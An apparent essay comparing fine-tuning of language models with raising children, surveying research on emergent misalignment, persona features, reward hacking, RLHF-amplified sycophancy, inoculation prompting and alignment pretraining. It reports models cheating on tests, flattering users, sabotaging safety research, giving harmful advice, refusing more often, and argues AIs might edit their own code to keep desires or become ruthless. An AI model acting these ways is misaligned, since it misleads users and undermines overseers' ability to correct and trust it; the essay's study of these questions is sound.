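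This makes the effect look rare, but *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) cites work that found it in models of many kinds and sizes. Differences in training data probably explain much of the disagreement. Schreiber and Goldstein themselves cite evidence that training on bad medical or security advice produces stronger misalignment than training on insecure code.

They also found that misalignment came late. DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned at least 93% of the coding task after about 1,000 examples, before its answers to other questions became measurably worse. In five of the seven affected runs, stopping early would have avoided misalignment while keeping at least 90% of the skill. A developer who tests for misalignment during training can often prevent it, if the tests include questions that reveal it.

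### A villain already in the model

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI investigated why such narrow training has such broad effects. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, they reproduced the result with insecure code, and then with bad advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects. A GPT-4o model trained to give wrong advice about cars suggested robbing a bank when a user needed money quickly.

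They then used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's internal activity into many features, each of which tends to respond to one kind of text. Out of 2.1 million features, they looked for those that became more active after the bad training and tested the effect of turning them up or down. The most influential one responded to quotations from morally dubious characters in the kind of text used for pretraining. Turning this "toxic persona" feature up made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and turning it down made the misaligned models behave better. Several other influential features responded to sarcasm.

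Wang and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning strengthens whichever of a pretrained model's personas make the training examples more probable. A persona that enjoys harming people is more likely than a conscientious programmer to provide unsafe code without a warning, so strengthening it helps the model fit the data. But that persona also has other habits, which appear in the model's answers about money or politics.

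Later work supports the idea that the villain comes from human writing. Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, searched a million web documents for text that activated similar features in four open models, and repeatedly found stories about villains and domination. Turning up single features made well-behaved models give misaligned answers up to 62% of the time, and turning them down brought misaligned models nearly back to normal.

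Rewards alone can also make a model broadly misaligned. This often happened when Wang and colleagues rewarded a reasoning model for bad answers without showing it any examples. Turing pointed out that rewards carry little information, but a little can be enough if training only has to select one of the characters the model already contains.

*Replicating the Emergent Misalignment model suggests it is unfiltered, not unaligned* proposes instead that the fine-tuning merely broke the controls that earlier training had added, so the model went back to predicting text without restraint. Schreiber and Goldstein's results partly fit this explanation, since models that behaved better at the start deteriorated more. But Wang and colleagues also tested a version of GPT-4o that had never received safety training. It gave some harmful answers from the start but became broadly misaligned only after training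 on the bad advice, so losing the safety training can't be the whole explanation. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* still calls the cause contested.

### About 120 good examples

The change was easy to reverse. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the GPT-4o that had learned from 6,000 pieces of insecure code on secure code instead. After about 120 examples, only 0.1% of its answers were misaligned. Correct health advice worked nearly as well, leaving 0.5% misaligned, although it had nothing to do with code. An American toddler gets about 120 corrections in two weeks for hurting others.

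However, OpenAI had already trained GPT-4o at length to be a helpful assistant, so the examples presumably recovered that persona rather than creating a good character. The experiment is more like reminding a well-brought-up child of her manners than bringing her up. Some kinds of bad behaviour also persisted in a broader set of tests.

The repair may also be less complete than it looks. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) trained misaligned models on up to 10,000 examples of helpful, harmless and honest conversation. GPT-4o then passed the usual tests almost perfectly. But when the researchers asked it to format its answers as Python code, which resembled the original bad examples, 0.41% of its answers were misaligned. That is low, but about ten times the rate without the code format.

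### Rewarding good behaviour

If training a model on bad advice about cars can make it worse in general, training it on good advice about health might make it better. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues, OpenAI, 2026) tested this. The researchers wrote conversations designed to call for one of 15 traits, such as truthfulness, fairness, caution about risks and openness to correction. In one, a user writing about turmeric as a treatment for Crohn's disease can't find a clinical trial that the model cited. The model earned a high reward if it plainly withdrew the claim and invented no new references.

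The researchers replaced 5% of the data in a reinforcement learning run with such conversations and compared the resulting model with one that had received the same amount of ordinary training. The new model did better on 44 of 53 tests that other people had written or that OpenAI had built for other purposes. The average gain was 9.1 percentage points. After a correction for the number of tests, 30 improvements and three declines were statistically significant.

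In another run, the 5% consisted entirely of conversations about health. The model improved on 17 of 19 tests unrelated to health, by 11.3 points on average. This broad improvement is the good counterpart of emergent misalignment. On a test of programming tasks that were impossible to complete honestly, for example, the model's score for not cheating rose from 13.6% to 40%, which is still poor.

The improvement came from the rewards, not from the subject matter of the conversations. The model improved significantly on seven of ten representative tests when the researchers rewarded the beneficial traits, but on none when they used the same conversations and rewarded general helpfulness and obedience to instructions.

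Some of the gain came from the model refusing more often. After fine-tuning, it refused 23.9% of requests in the alignment tests, up from 13.2%, and 2.7% of everyday requests, up from 1.5%. But when Jagadeesh and colleagues compared only cases in which neither model refused, the fine-tuned model was still better on 19 of 20 tests. The average gain was smaller, at 3.6 points, on tests built from real users' conversations.

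It is also debatable whether this counts as a little feedback. Five per cent of a large reinforcement learning run can still be a lot of training, and each conversation came with its own written grading criteria, which parents rarely give when they tell a child "no". The study is better evidence that good behaviour can spread to new areas than that a few corrections will produce it.

### When the same act means something else

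The comparison with code for a class showed that a model can learn different things from identical answers, depending on what the user asked for. In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic found a similar effect in more realistic training. They studied reward hacking, getting a high score by exploiting flaws in the scoring instead of doing the task. As Jagadeesh and colleagues recount, models that learned to cheat on programming tasks began misbehaving in other ways at about the same time, including trying to sabotage safety research. According to Dubiński and colleagues, this wider misbehaviour fell substantially when the training instructions described the cheating as permitted.

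*Inoculation Prompting* (Tan, Woodruff and colleagues, 2025) studied this method in simpler settings. They trained a model on answers written in Spanish and entirely in capital letters. If each training example began with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish", the trained model answered in English without that instruction, but still used capitals. They then put "You are a malicious, evil assistant" in front of the insecure-code examples. The model still learned to write insecure code, but mostly behaved well elsewhere. An instruction that did not mention the bad behaviour did not have this benefit.

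Tan and colleagues think the instruction makes the bad answers less surprising, so training puts less pressure on the model to change in general. Wichers and colleagues (2025), in a separate paper also called *Inoculation Prompting*, found that instructions that elicited the unwanted behaviour more strongly before training were better at preventing the model from learning it.

A calculation like the one about a mother's rules shows why the request matters. Suppose that when nobody has asked for a security hole, a helpful assistant puts one in 1% of its answers and a malicious assistant puts one in 50%. Each unrequested hole then multiplies the odds that the assistant is malicious by 50. If the user has asked for a hole, both assistants will supply it, so the example leaves the odds unchanged. Training can have much the same result without literally calculating these odds, because it favours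 whatever makes the examples more probable.

A child also has to work out what a reaction means before she can generalise from it. If a father praises his daughter for bluffing at cards, she is unlikely to think he is teaching her to lie, because she knows they are playing a game. If he used the same praise when she deceived her brother at breakfast, she might draw a very different lesson. The setting affects how far a lesson spreads in both children and models.

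The similarity may go no deeper than that. The girl understands her father's purpose, but the experiments don't require a model to consider what its trainers want, since the results can be explained by which character would plausibly have written the training answers. Tan and colleagues found that even odd tastes can suggest a bad character. Few children would conclude from liking bad music that they should also be cruel, but a model trained to express harmless, unpopular preferences, such as a love of out-of-tune recorder solos, became somewhat misaligned.

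A model may also learn the wrong boundary for what is permitted. Dubiński and colleagues retested models that had learned to write insecure code for a class. GPT-4.1 gave almost no misaligned answers to ordinary questions. When the question mentioned preparing materials for a class, 7.1% of its answers were misaligned, even though the user had not asked for anything harmful. For GPT-4o, the figure was only 0.3%. GPT-4.1 seems to have learned to treat the mention of a class as a cue for bad behaviour in general, like a child who cheats at everything whenever there are cards on the table.

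### Bad lessons spread too

Fine-tuning that works through existing personas will amplify a developer's mistakes along with the intended lessons. Wang and colleagues found mild misalignment when a quarter of the health advice in a dataset was subtly wrong, but for code it took three quarters. Subtly wrong advice also did slightly more damage than obviously wrong advice, and people checking the data are more likely to miss it.

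A small share of bad data can also have effects that ordinary tests do not detect. Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, a fifth of them for fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time when the user was bored on a fishing trip, but never when the user was bored on a road trip. In other experiments, a model trained on data with only 5% insecure code gave misaligned answers when the prompt resembled a coding task.

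Parents make mistakes too, but rewarding a child for careless homework doesn't usually turn her against humanity. Jagadeesh and colleagues have some evidence that models can become more stable as well. They fine-tuned two models on harmful medical advice and measured how their scores changed on a set of general alignment questions, on a scale from 0 to 1. The score fell by 0.07 for the model that had already received the training in beneficial traits, and by 0.46 for the model that hadn't. But the second model had also missed the ordinary reinforcement learning, so the first model's extra stability may come from longer training of any kind.

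### Do values generalise as well as abilities?

Some alignment researchers argue that abilities will carry over to new situations more reliably than values. Almost any task can make a model more capable, because its mistakes keep showing up in the results. A model with a wrong rule for leap years will eventually produce dates that don't match, and if it is clever it will find and fix the error. But if its trainers want to teach kindness and sometimes give high scores to flattery, the model may come to like flattery, and flattering users produces no such mismatch. If the model notices this liking, it can only judge it by the values it already has, and it may decide to keep it.

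Millidge replies that judging a situation is easier than changing it. The fine-tuning experiments give another reason for optimism. If good traits come together in a persona, trainers do not have to correct every fault separately. A model that is mostly honest and considerate would also have grounds to see its flattery as a lapse.

The traits are only loosely connected, though. Jagadeesh and colleagues compared OpenAI models from o3 to GPT-5.5 on many alignment tests. The average correlation between pairs of tests was about 0.11, and a single common factor accounted for 28% of the variation, somewhat more than chance would produce. So a model can be good in many respects and still have a serious fault.

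The reply also assumes that training strengthens the persona the trainers wanted. Rewards for honesty might produce a model that is honest everywhere, or one that is honest only when somebody can check. The two give the same answers whenever a competent person is grading them, so more rewards of the same kind will not favour one over the other. A tester can tell them apart only by observing the model when it believes nobody can check.

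## Does a pretrained model have what makes correction work in children?

Correction works on a child partly because, without being taught, she gets upset when other people cry and wants her parents to be pleased with her. A critic can therefore accept that parents teach values with little feedback and still deny that the same teaching would have any effect on a machine. Eliezer Yudkowsky made this argument in his 2008 essay "Detached Lever Fallacy", years before large language models existed.

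### The lever and the machinery

The title comes from an old science-fiction show that Yudkowsky knew only by hearsay. The heroes capture an alien ship that can pass through asteroids. Their captain decides that a lever on the bridge makes the ship dematerialise, so he takes it back to his own ship, which can then dematerialise too. In reality, the lever would do nothing without the machinery it controlled on the alien ship.

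Yudkowsky thinks that people who hope to raise a kind AI in a loving family are making the captain's mistake. His argument goes roughly like this:

1. People notice what varies. Some parents are kinder or stricter than others, whereas the brain mechanisms that respond to kindness are hidden and much the same in nearly every child. Upbringing therefore gets the credit for what the two produce together.
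2. A response that depends on circumstances takes more machinery than one that doesn't. An animal that grows a thick coat only in cold weather needs everything that a permanently furry animal needs, plus a way to sense the cold and a link from that sense to the fur.
3. A child's response to her upbringing is of this kind. People tend to return kindness for kindness and hatred for hatred because evolution built that tendency into them.
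4. An AI will not have this machinery unless its programmers put it there.
5. A loving family therefore gives no reason to expect a kind AI. A machine that wants only to make paperclips will still want only that after a happy childhood.

Yudkowsky supports the third step mainly with examples. One is that nobody could raise a fish as a Mormon. Another is that children who grow up hearing a makeshift mixture of languages turn it into a language with a full grammar, so they must contribute something of their own. He also mentions the Soviet Union's failure to raise selfless workers, but this is weaker evidence because Soviet children learned from their families and everyday shortages as well as from propaganda.

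One reader objected to the second step, pointing out that a program that multiplies any two numbers is simpler than one that multiplies any two except 6 and 13. Similarly, a general ability to learn might produce thousands of different responses to circumstances without separate machinery for each. A child may therefore need less machinery to respond to her parents than Yudkowsky implies, but she still needs some.

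### Drives plus experience

Byrnes turns the same idea into a proposal, which he admits is oversimplified:

suitable innate social drives + suitable life experience = an AI with prosocial goals and values.

Byrnes has in mind a future AI that learns as he believes the brain does, with a built-in reward system shaping what it wants. A loving family would give such an AI experience, but not the reward system. A rock gains nothing from a loving family, and chimpanzees raised in human homes have mauled people. In an online discussion, Byrnes imagined a machine that wanders around a family's house until it finds a chessboard, then plays against itself for ten years. Its surroundings are the same as a child's, but it doesn't have anything like a childhood, because that depends on what the child wants to do there. Most children play together because they enjoy it, without an adult making them.

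Byrnes also expects the effects of a good upbringing to fade in an AI that continues learning after its release, much as he thinks they do when children leave home. The AI's drives would then determine which habits it kept. He thinks early experience could still matter, because the AI might act irreversibly, or edit its own code to preserve its early desires, before later experience could change those desires.

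Byrnes thinks that if designers could install the right drives, raising an AI in a loving family would probably work, but slowly. An AI that ran a thousand times faster than a brain could get 20 years of experience in about a week if it didn't have to wait for human parents to speak. He suggests that it might learn mostly from videos of people instead.

Finding the drives is the harder problem. Pope and Belrose are encouraged by how simple human drives seem to be. In *Thoughts on “AI is easy to control” by Pope & Belrose*, Byrnes replies that a simple solution is no use until someone finds it. Byrnes guesses that the drives behind compassion could be described in only hundreds of lines of simplified code, but nobody knows what those lines are.

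### What a language model copies

A language model learns its responses from text, whereas Yudkowsky's fourth step assumes that programmers write them. He asked whether anyone would write code, line by line, to make an AI resent its low status and plot rebellion like a sullen teenager. A language model's pretraining text contains many scenes in which someone softens after a kindness, apologises after a reproof or changes her mind when she hears a good reason. To predict such text, the model has to learn which response tends to follow which treatment, and it can then produce those responses itself.

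A model may also copy the way human values shape plans. In his AXRP interview, Pope says that people's values partly consist of which plans occur to them. Someone wondering how to get a friend's mother out of a burning building thinks of firefighters, not of an explosion that would throw her body clear. A pretrained model should tend to suggest the same kinds of plans, because it learned to continue text by people who think this way.

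*Can't we just train it to act like a human?*, a page on the companion website to a book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, replies that imitating a trait is different from having it. For example, an AI that imitates a drunk person does not become drunk. This is true, because being drunk requires alcohol in the blood. But a model that reliably gives the same answers as someone who can multiply is multiplying, and a self-driving car that imitated drunk drivers would have the same accidents without being drunk. Safety depends on whether a model that imitates considerate people will keep acting considerately in situations unlike those in its training text, and the example of drunkenness does not show whether it will.

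The human responses that a model copies include bad ones. Mistreated characters in novels plot revenge, so a model can learn to react like a sullen teenager without any programmer writing that behavior. Models also don't always respond as a person would. In *Foom & Doom 2* (2025), Byrnes mentions the death threats made by Microsoft's Bing chatbot as a possible example.

Fine-tuning may also make little use of the responses to correction that a model has copied from people. When a mother says "that hurt him", her daughter changes because of how she reacts to the words. If a user says the same to a chatbot, the model may write a convincing apology, but its weights stay the same and the next conversation usually starts afresh. Fine-tuning does change the weights, but often through a score that never appears in the text the model reads. Developers could therefore train a model without using its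 response to reproof, even if it responds much as people do.

Byrnes makes a related point about knowledge in the discussion below his 2026 essay on artificial superintelligence, *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*. He thinks a language model can imitate a person before and after a month of studying an unfamiliar branch of mathematics, but not the process by which the person learns. If the same is true of morality, a model could write convincingly as a selfish child or as the considerate adult she became without having copied the process that changed her.

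### Imitating without wanting to

Byrnes argues in *Foom & Doom 2* that people imitate others because they want to, even if they don't notice the want. Someone is more likely to try skateboarding if she sees a person she admires take it up, and less likely if she despises that person. Perceiving and acting are also separate operations in the brain. Her brain predicts sounds when she listens to a friend, and sends commands to her mouth when she speaks. Predicting the friend's words does not make her say them, so something has to motivate her to copy him. Byrnes thinks this motive always comes from rewards, directly or indirectly.

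A pretrained model needs no such motive to imitate what it observes, because training on a word directly makes the model more likely to output that word in similar contexts. A brain has separate expectations and desires, but in a pretrained model there is no obvious difference between expecting a word and wanting it.

Byrnes illustrated this with a model that learns to predict video of family life. When the mother says "How are" and pauses, a child might wait for the rest of the question and then answer it. The model would continue "you doing, my sweet child?", because those words usually come next. It would output "I'm hungry" when people typically say it. If its designers added an internal hunger signal, the model would learn to ignore it because the signal would not help predict the video.

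On this account, Yudkowsky was right that a machine may lack the motives that lead a child to adopt her parents' ways. But he concluded too quickly that it could not acquire similar ways, since a language model can copy them without having the motives.

Motives such as affection and admiration make children selective about whom they copy. A girl who loves her grandmother may copy her patience and ignore the rudeness of a neighbour she dislikes. A pretrained model copies both the patience and the rudeness, so fine-tuning has to select between them.

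An AI that was not built to imitate people would be in a worse position. Suppose it sees a man queue for ice cream. It learns that people who queue get ice cream and that nobody minds. If it wants ice cream, it may queue too, but it has no reason to queue when it could safely get ice cream faster by pushing in. Most people who see the man also pick up some sense of how one ought to behave, which Byrnes attributes to an innate drive.

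### Approval Reward

Byrnes calls the drive Approval Reward and describes it in *6 reasons why “alignment-is-hard” discourse seems alien to human intuitions, and vice-versa* (2025). It is a hypothetical part of the brain's reward system that responds most strongly when two people are paying attention to each other. When a girl shows her aunt a drawing, she feels good if her aunt looks pleased, and bad if her aunt looks annoyed. The response then spreads to similar situations, including imagined ones. When the girl shares her sweets, she can get a small reward by picturing how pleased her aunt would be, even if her aunt is miles away. Byrnes suspects this happens thousands of times a day in most people.

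If Byrnes is right, Approval Reward helps explain how children come to follow rules when they are alone. They feel proud of doing what the people they admire would approve of. The drive would also explain why they imitate some people rather than others. Byrnes observes that 13-year-olds copy the norms of 17-year-olds and ignore those of 40-year-olds.

An ordinary reward would have a different effect. Suppose a robot's owner secretly presses a reward button whenever she notices it following a rule. Byrnes expects the robot to develop a desire to be noticed following the rule, which gives it no reason to follow the rule in private. Approval Reward, by contrast, responds to a person's own thoughts, so the girl can feel uncomfortable about a plan to deceive her aunt before she has done anything. It can also affect which desires she wants to have. She may wish she did not crave sweets because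 she thinks the people she admires would disapprove.

The theory is speculative. Byrnes traces the drive to groups of cells in the hypothalamus that, as far as he knows, nobody has identified. Kochanska's idea that a child comes to see herself as good could explain some of the same behaviour. A drive for approval also would not always do good, since it leads people to flatter others and avoid blame. One reader of the essay claimed to have replaced the imagined judge with an invented character and become proud of selfish acts as a result. An AI that could edit its own code might make such a change much more easily.

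Byrnes thinks many disagreements between optimists and pessimists about AI depend on whether future systems will have something like Approval Reward. Optimists see that people and today's language models are not usually ruthless, and expect the same of later systems. Pessimists often reason about idealised agents that have goals but no concern for approval, which would deceive people whenever it helped them reach those goals.

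For example, Byrnes quotes the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who thinks that if we were trying to help some creatures and they hated how we were doing it, normal people would say we should try another way. An agent with something like Approval Reward would probably agree, but one without it might treat the creatures' protests as an obstacle.

Byrnes expects AI agents that learn mainly by reinforcement to lack Approval Reward unless programmers build it into the reward, which nobody yet knows how to do. He thinks the drive may not even fit the usual theory of agents that maximise a fixed measure of value. Language models show some of the behaviour that Approval Reward produces in people, because they imitate people. Pessimists consider this behaviour fake or fragile, and optimists disagree. Byrnes takes no side, because he doesn't expect language models to lead to AI with the full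 range of human abilities. Language models have become far more capable since he wrote, so it is now more pressing to know whether this behaviour is fake or fragile.

### Does morality need special genes?

Pope attributes less to evolution. In *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”*, he draws on shard theory to argue that people form values through a fairly simple process that works on much the same principles as deep learning, the method behind language models. If he is right, a child may not need special genes for morality, and her learning resembles a model's more than the lever argument implies.

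People who share this view doubt that moral philosophy was much use to our distant ancestors. They see little reason for evolution to have favoured a particular way of deciding, for example, whether a promise binds someone who made it under a misunderstanding. But any learner with several values has to work out how to apply them to new cases, and a few sensible methods may suit nearly all such learners. Critics reply that human moral reasoning rests on instincts for following norms and sometimes resisting them. An AI without these instincts might extend its values in a way that appals us and see nothing wrong with the result.

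Pope says that other people's feedback helps determine which of our tendencies we count as values. A programmer might gladly take a pill that made her better at JavaScript than at Python, but she would want to remain a good person. Byrnes could accept this and add that feedback has this effect only on someone who cares what others think. Even Heyes, who rejects a specialised mechanism for norms, believes that infants are born unusually sociable. Pope's argument is a good reason to doubt that genes supply moral rules, but it does not show that children could learn morality without any social drives, and Yudkowsky's objection depends only on those drives.

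In the AXRP interview, Pope also says he would copy the process that forms human values instead of trying to specify the values, because we don't know everything that matters about them. He compares the choice to reproducing a painting by photographing it or by asking a painter to make another. The photograph would be more accurate in every respect that a camera records, but the painter might also reproduce the texture of the brushstrokes or the smell of the paint, which nobody had thought to record.

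Pretraining on text captures what people wrote in great detail, but it could miss whatever kept them decent without being put into words. Pope can answer that people also learn mostly by prediction, so the two processes are similar. His answer is weaker if Byrnes is right about how people imitate, because then people and models differ in how they turn observations into behaviour.

### Concern or talk of concern

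A model that comforts its users and objects to cruelty may have copied the concern behind such behaviour, or only the way concerned people talk. Asking it won't show which, because the answer would sound the same either way. Training it on more caring answers might not instill the concern. Byrnes says that psychologists who try to teach psychopaths to care about others sometimes just make them better at faking empathy.

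He does give one reason to trust a model that imitates people. People who are kind in human writing usually aren't hiding a plot, so a model that continues text as people do should usually stay kind too. He therefore finds it implausible that the niceness of the language models he knew in 2025 was a front for scheming. But this is a judgement about what is likely, and developers could check it more directly.

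Researchers could test whether a model responds to harm that nobody describes in emotional language. Suppose the model is clearing old entries from a hospital database, and one of them schedules a patient's dialysis. A second version of the task adds a message from the patient begging the staff not to cancel. If the model can explain what missing dialysis would do but stops only in the second version, it is probably reacting to the patient's distressed language. If it stops in both, it has at least connected its knowledge of the consequences to its actions. The test would be more demanding if stopping also lowered the model's score.

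Researchers could also look for patterns of activity inside the model that appear when it discusses someone's suffering, and check whether they also appear while it plans an unrelated task. They could then suppress those patterns. If the model's language became colder but its decisions stayed the same, its apparent concern would be mostly a way of talking. If its decisions became more harmful while its other abilities stayed the same, that would be good evidence that the model had copied something that partly functions as concern.

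A test of correction would bear more directly on the comparison with children. Developers could fine-tune one copy of a model not to do a few harmful things, and fine-tune a second copy on the same examples plus an explanation of who gets hurt. A child who understands the explanation can apply it to acts that look different. If the second copy did the same and the first did not, the model would be using the explanation to generalise. But this would not show that it cared about the victims, because an intelligent psychopath could also work out which other acts the explanation covers.

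### What more reinforcement learning might wear away

Even if a model has copied real concern, later training could weaken that concern. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a model gets a reward when an automatic check confirms that it has succeeded, for example when its code passes a set of tests. The check usually doesn't measure whether a decent person would approve of how the model succeeded.

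In *Foom & Doom 2*, Byrnes estimates that about 99% of language models' ability comes from imitation. He illustrates this with partly made-up figures for a difficult proof. An untrained model has a 1 in 10^50 chance of writing it. Pretraining raises the chance to 0.1%, RLHF to 1%, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards to 30%. If each doubling of the chance counts as one bit, pretraining contributes about 156 bits and the later stages about 8, so imitation's share in this example is 95% rather than 99%. A chapter title in Shapira's 2026 interview with Byrnes calls the later stages a "thin layer".

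But a thin layer can have a large effect. Eight bits are enough to pick one persona out of 256, and that persona could be ruthless, as in the experiments on insecure code.

Byrnes divides a pretrained model's behaviour into kindness that lasts, kindness that would turn into betrayal if the opportunity arose, and everything else, such as grumpiness or incoherence. RLHF rewards kind answers but cannot distinguish the two kinds of kindness. If the three shares were 50%, 5% and 45%, and RLHF removed everything else, the first two would grow to about 91% and 9%, so lasting kindness would still be ten times as common. Rewarding success can favour betrayal, because betrayal sometimes succeeds where decency fails. If each round of training shifted the ratio by 20% towards betrayal, the two kinds of kindness would be about equally common after 13 rounds.

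Real training is much messier than this, and the size of the shift is unknown. Byrnes bases his concern partly on users' reports that newer models lied and cheated more than earlier ones. Some of that behaviour came from faulty tests that rewarded cheating, and developers can fix those tests. He asks whether making models more capable would still make them less decent after the fixes. OpenAI's experiment with rewards for beneficial traits suggests that reinforcement learning can also strengthen good behaviour, so any loss of decency probably depends on what developers reward.

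In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI*, Byrnes argues that the downside will become very large. He thinks an AI can get impressive abilities in practice only by imitating people or by searching for actions that achieve a goal. Such a search tends to turn "it's bad to lie" into "it's bad to get caught lying". He argues that an AI would have to depend mainly on such searches to go far beyond human knowledge.

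Byrnes imagines millions of language models in a sealed virtual world for the equivalent of thousands of years. To make scientific progress, they would need a way to decide which new ideas to keep. He thinks that method would have to favour ideas that help achieve goals, and that over the centuries this would dilute whatever the models had learned from people.

One reader replied that human inventors also pursue goals, and most of them are not ruthless, so a model that began by imitating people might keep human goals as it gets better at pursuing them. Byrnes attributes the inventors' decency to social drives, which keep rewarding it throughout their lives, including while they learn to get what they want. After pretraining, the concern for others that a model copied from people gets no such reward unless its developers provide one.

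Developers could measure how much this matters by repeating tests like the one with the hospital database throughout a long run of reinforcement learning. They could reward one copy of a model only for success, and another for decent conduct as well. If the first copy became more callous even when its tasks offered no reward for cheating, the tradeoff Byrnes describes would be real. The second copy would show whether developers can avoid it by also rewarding decent conduct.

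## How else does fine-tuning differ from raising a child?

Even if a language model cared about other people as a child does, fine-tuning it would not be much like raising a child. Some of the differences make a developer's job harder than a parent's, and others make it easier. The most basic difference is in what happens inside the learner after a correction.

### What a reward strengthens

A girl tells her aunt, "Your poem is lovely," and her father smiles. He may be pleased because she told the truth or because she was kind. If she takes his smile as a message, she will try to work out which he meant, and she can ask him.

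A model in reinforcement learning gets no chance to ask. After each answer, the training procedure changes every weight by roughly

change in the weight = *s* × (*r* − *b*) × *g*.

Here *r* is the reward for the answer, *b* is the average reward for the model's answers to that question, and *s* sets the size of the step. *g* measures how much more probable the answer would become if the weight were slightly larger. When an answer's reward is above average, weights with a positive *g* increase and weights with a negative *g* decrease, but the formula has no term for why the answer was good.

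Imagine a model with only two weights, one for honesty and one for flattery, both starting at zero. A user shows it a good poem. Honesty and flattery both favour praise, which earns a reward of 1, while criticism earns 0. At first the model praises the poem half the time, so the average reward is 0.5. If *s* is 0.4 and *g* is 0.5 for both weights, a single answer that praises the poem changes them as follows:

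honesty: 0.4 × (1 − 0.5) × 0.5 = +0.1

flattery: 0.4 × (1 − 0.5) × 0.5 = +0.1

More good poems will keep strengthening honesty and flattery equally, because both lead to praise. With a bad poem, honesty leads to criticism while flattery still leads to praise. If the rater rewards criticism, she strengthens honesty and weakens flattery, and if she rewards praise, she does the reverse. A real model has billions of weights and no single one for honesty, but training can still strengthen two tendencies together whenever they lead to the same answer.

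Feedback like this can teach quickly when the rater sees everything that matters. Christian (2025), in *Computational Frameworks for Human Care*, describes how DeepMind and OpenAI taught a simulated robot to do a backflip in 2017. A person watched pairs of short clips of the robot and picked the better clip in each pair. A few hundred choices, made over about an hour, were enough. Unlike a backflip, a compliment doesn't show the rater everything that matters, because she can't see whether honesty or flattery produced it.

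Raters also tend to like agreement. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) cites an analysis of Anthropic's training data that found people were more likely to prefer an answer if it matched the user's beliefs. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it made the model too flattering.

Training can amplify such a bias. In RLHF, developers usually train a separate reward model to predict which of two answers a rater would prefer, then use its scores as rewards. Under the standard formula (explained in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, 2025), raters would choose an answer that scores one point higher than the other about 73% of the time. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyses how training then changes the model. In the ideal case, it multiplies the original probability of each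 answer by *e*^(*β* × reward), where *β* is the strength of the training, and rescales the results to add up to 1.

Suppose a model agrees with 20% of users' mistakes before training, and raters prefer agreement to correction 73% of the time. With *β* = 1, the model will agree with 40% of the mistakes, and with *β* = 2 it will agree with 65%. A model that never agreed with mistakes would not start, because this kind of training only reweights answers the model might already give. In computational experiments, Shapira and colleagues found that reward models often favoured agreement and that this changed behaviour in every configuration they tried. They also worked out a remedy, which is to subtract from the reward the smallest penalty for agreement that stops the model from agreeing more often, whereas a parent who has been smiling at flattery has no remedy as exact.

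Children exploit rewards too, even though they can interpret what the rewards are for. Christian recounts how the economist Joshua Gans paid his daughter a dollar each time she helped her little brother use the toilet, then found her forcing him to drink water. When the cognitive scientist Tom Griffiths praised his daughter for sweeping up crumbs, she tipped them back onto the floor and swept them up again. Christian compares the girls to a football-playing program that earned points for taking possession of the ball and learned to vibrate beside it to take possession many times a second. The girls presumably knew what their fathers wanted. But fine-tuning with rewards involves little besides the rewards, whereas parents, as Christian points out, use incentives like these as a short-term tactic, and the rest of the relationship doesn't depend on them.

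A model's existing beliefs about a reward also seem to affect it less than one would expect in a child. A girl who has learned that bluffing is part of a card game doesn't need a reminder before every hand. In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) tested whether a lesson taught in advance works similarly for a model. They rewarded Llama 3.3 for passing faulty tests on 103 coding problems, which it could do by cheating. As in earlier experiments, models that learned to cheat became misaligned more generally, unless the training prompt said that cheating was acceptable.

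The researchers then tried to teach the model the same thing beforehand, using about 56,000 synthetic documents that described such cheating as a useful way to find flaws in tests. The model came to endorse this view and defended it in debates. But after it learned to cheat, it scored 0.37 to 0.55 for misalignment across runs, while models that had not read the documents scored 0.25 to 0.36. Jose and Stastny suspect that the documents strengthened the model's existing link between cheating and bad character. When documents instead linked cheating to particular ethical views, which the model had not associated with cheating before, it did adopt those views as it learned to cheat. So earlier lessons can change what a model learns from a reward, but they may not override what it learned in pretraining.

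### Villains before lessons

A two-year-old who bites her brother doesn't know what blackmail is. By the time she finds out, she has spent years with people she loves and has often felt sorry for hurting them. Her concepts, motives and relationships have developed together, so she usually has some resistance to a new kind of wrongdoing before she is able to commit it. A pretrained model, by contrast, has been trained on text about blackmail, poisoning and military coups before anyone corrects its behavior. The experiments with insecure code show why this is dangerous, since a little training was enough to bring out a villainous persona that the model had learned from human writing.

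This order also has advantages. A model can follow an explanation that would baffle a toddler, and its developers can choose what it reads before they correct it. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, and varied only what the models read about AI. They then gave the models thousands of scenarios with two possible actions, one of which was misaligned. A model trained on ordinary web text chose the misaligned action 45% of the time. Removing most discussion of AI from the text lowered this rate to 31%. Keeping that discussion and adding synthetic stories and articles about well-behaved AI systems, about 1% of the text, lowered the rate to 9%.

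The benefit extended to questions that the added documents did not cover, where the rate of bad choices fell from 40% to 6%. It also survived fine-tuning. After both models were fine-tuned identically and given a prompt that asked for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the model trained on the extra documents chose badly 9% of the time and the ordinary model 34%. Most of the benefit remained when the researchers added the documents only in the last tenth of training before fine-tuning. Aydin and colleagues recommend including good examples from the start, but if this result holds for larger models, that isn't necessary. However, choosing the better of two described actions is much easier than behaving well during a long task.

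Learning about bad AI behaviour may even help a model behave well. Tice and colleagues gave another model extra documents about badly behaved AI systems, and before fine-tuning it chose the misaligned action 51% of the time. But after fine-tuning, it behaved better than the model trained on ordinary text. The researchers suggest that fine-tuning can target bad behaviour more easily if the model has learned a lot about it.

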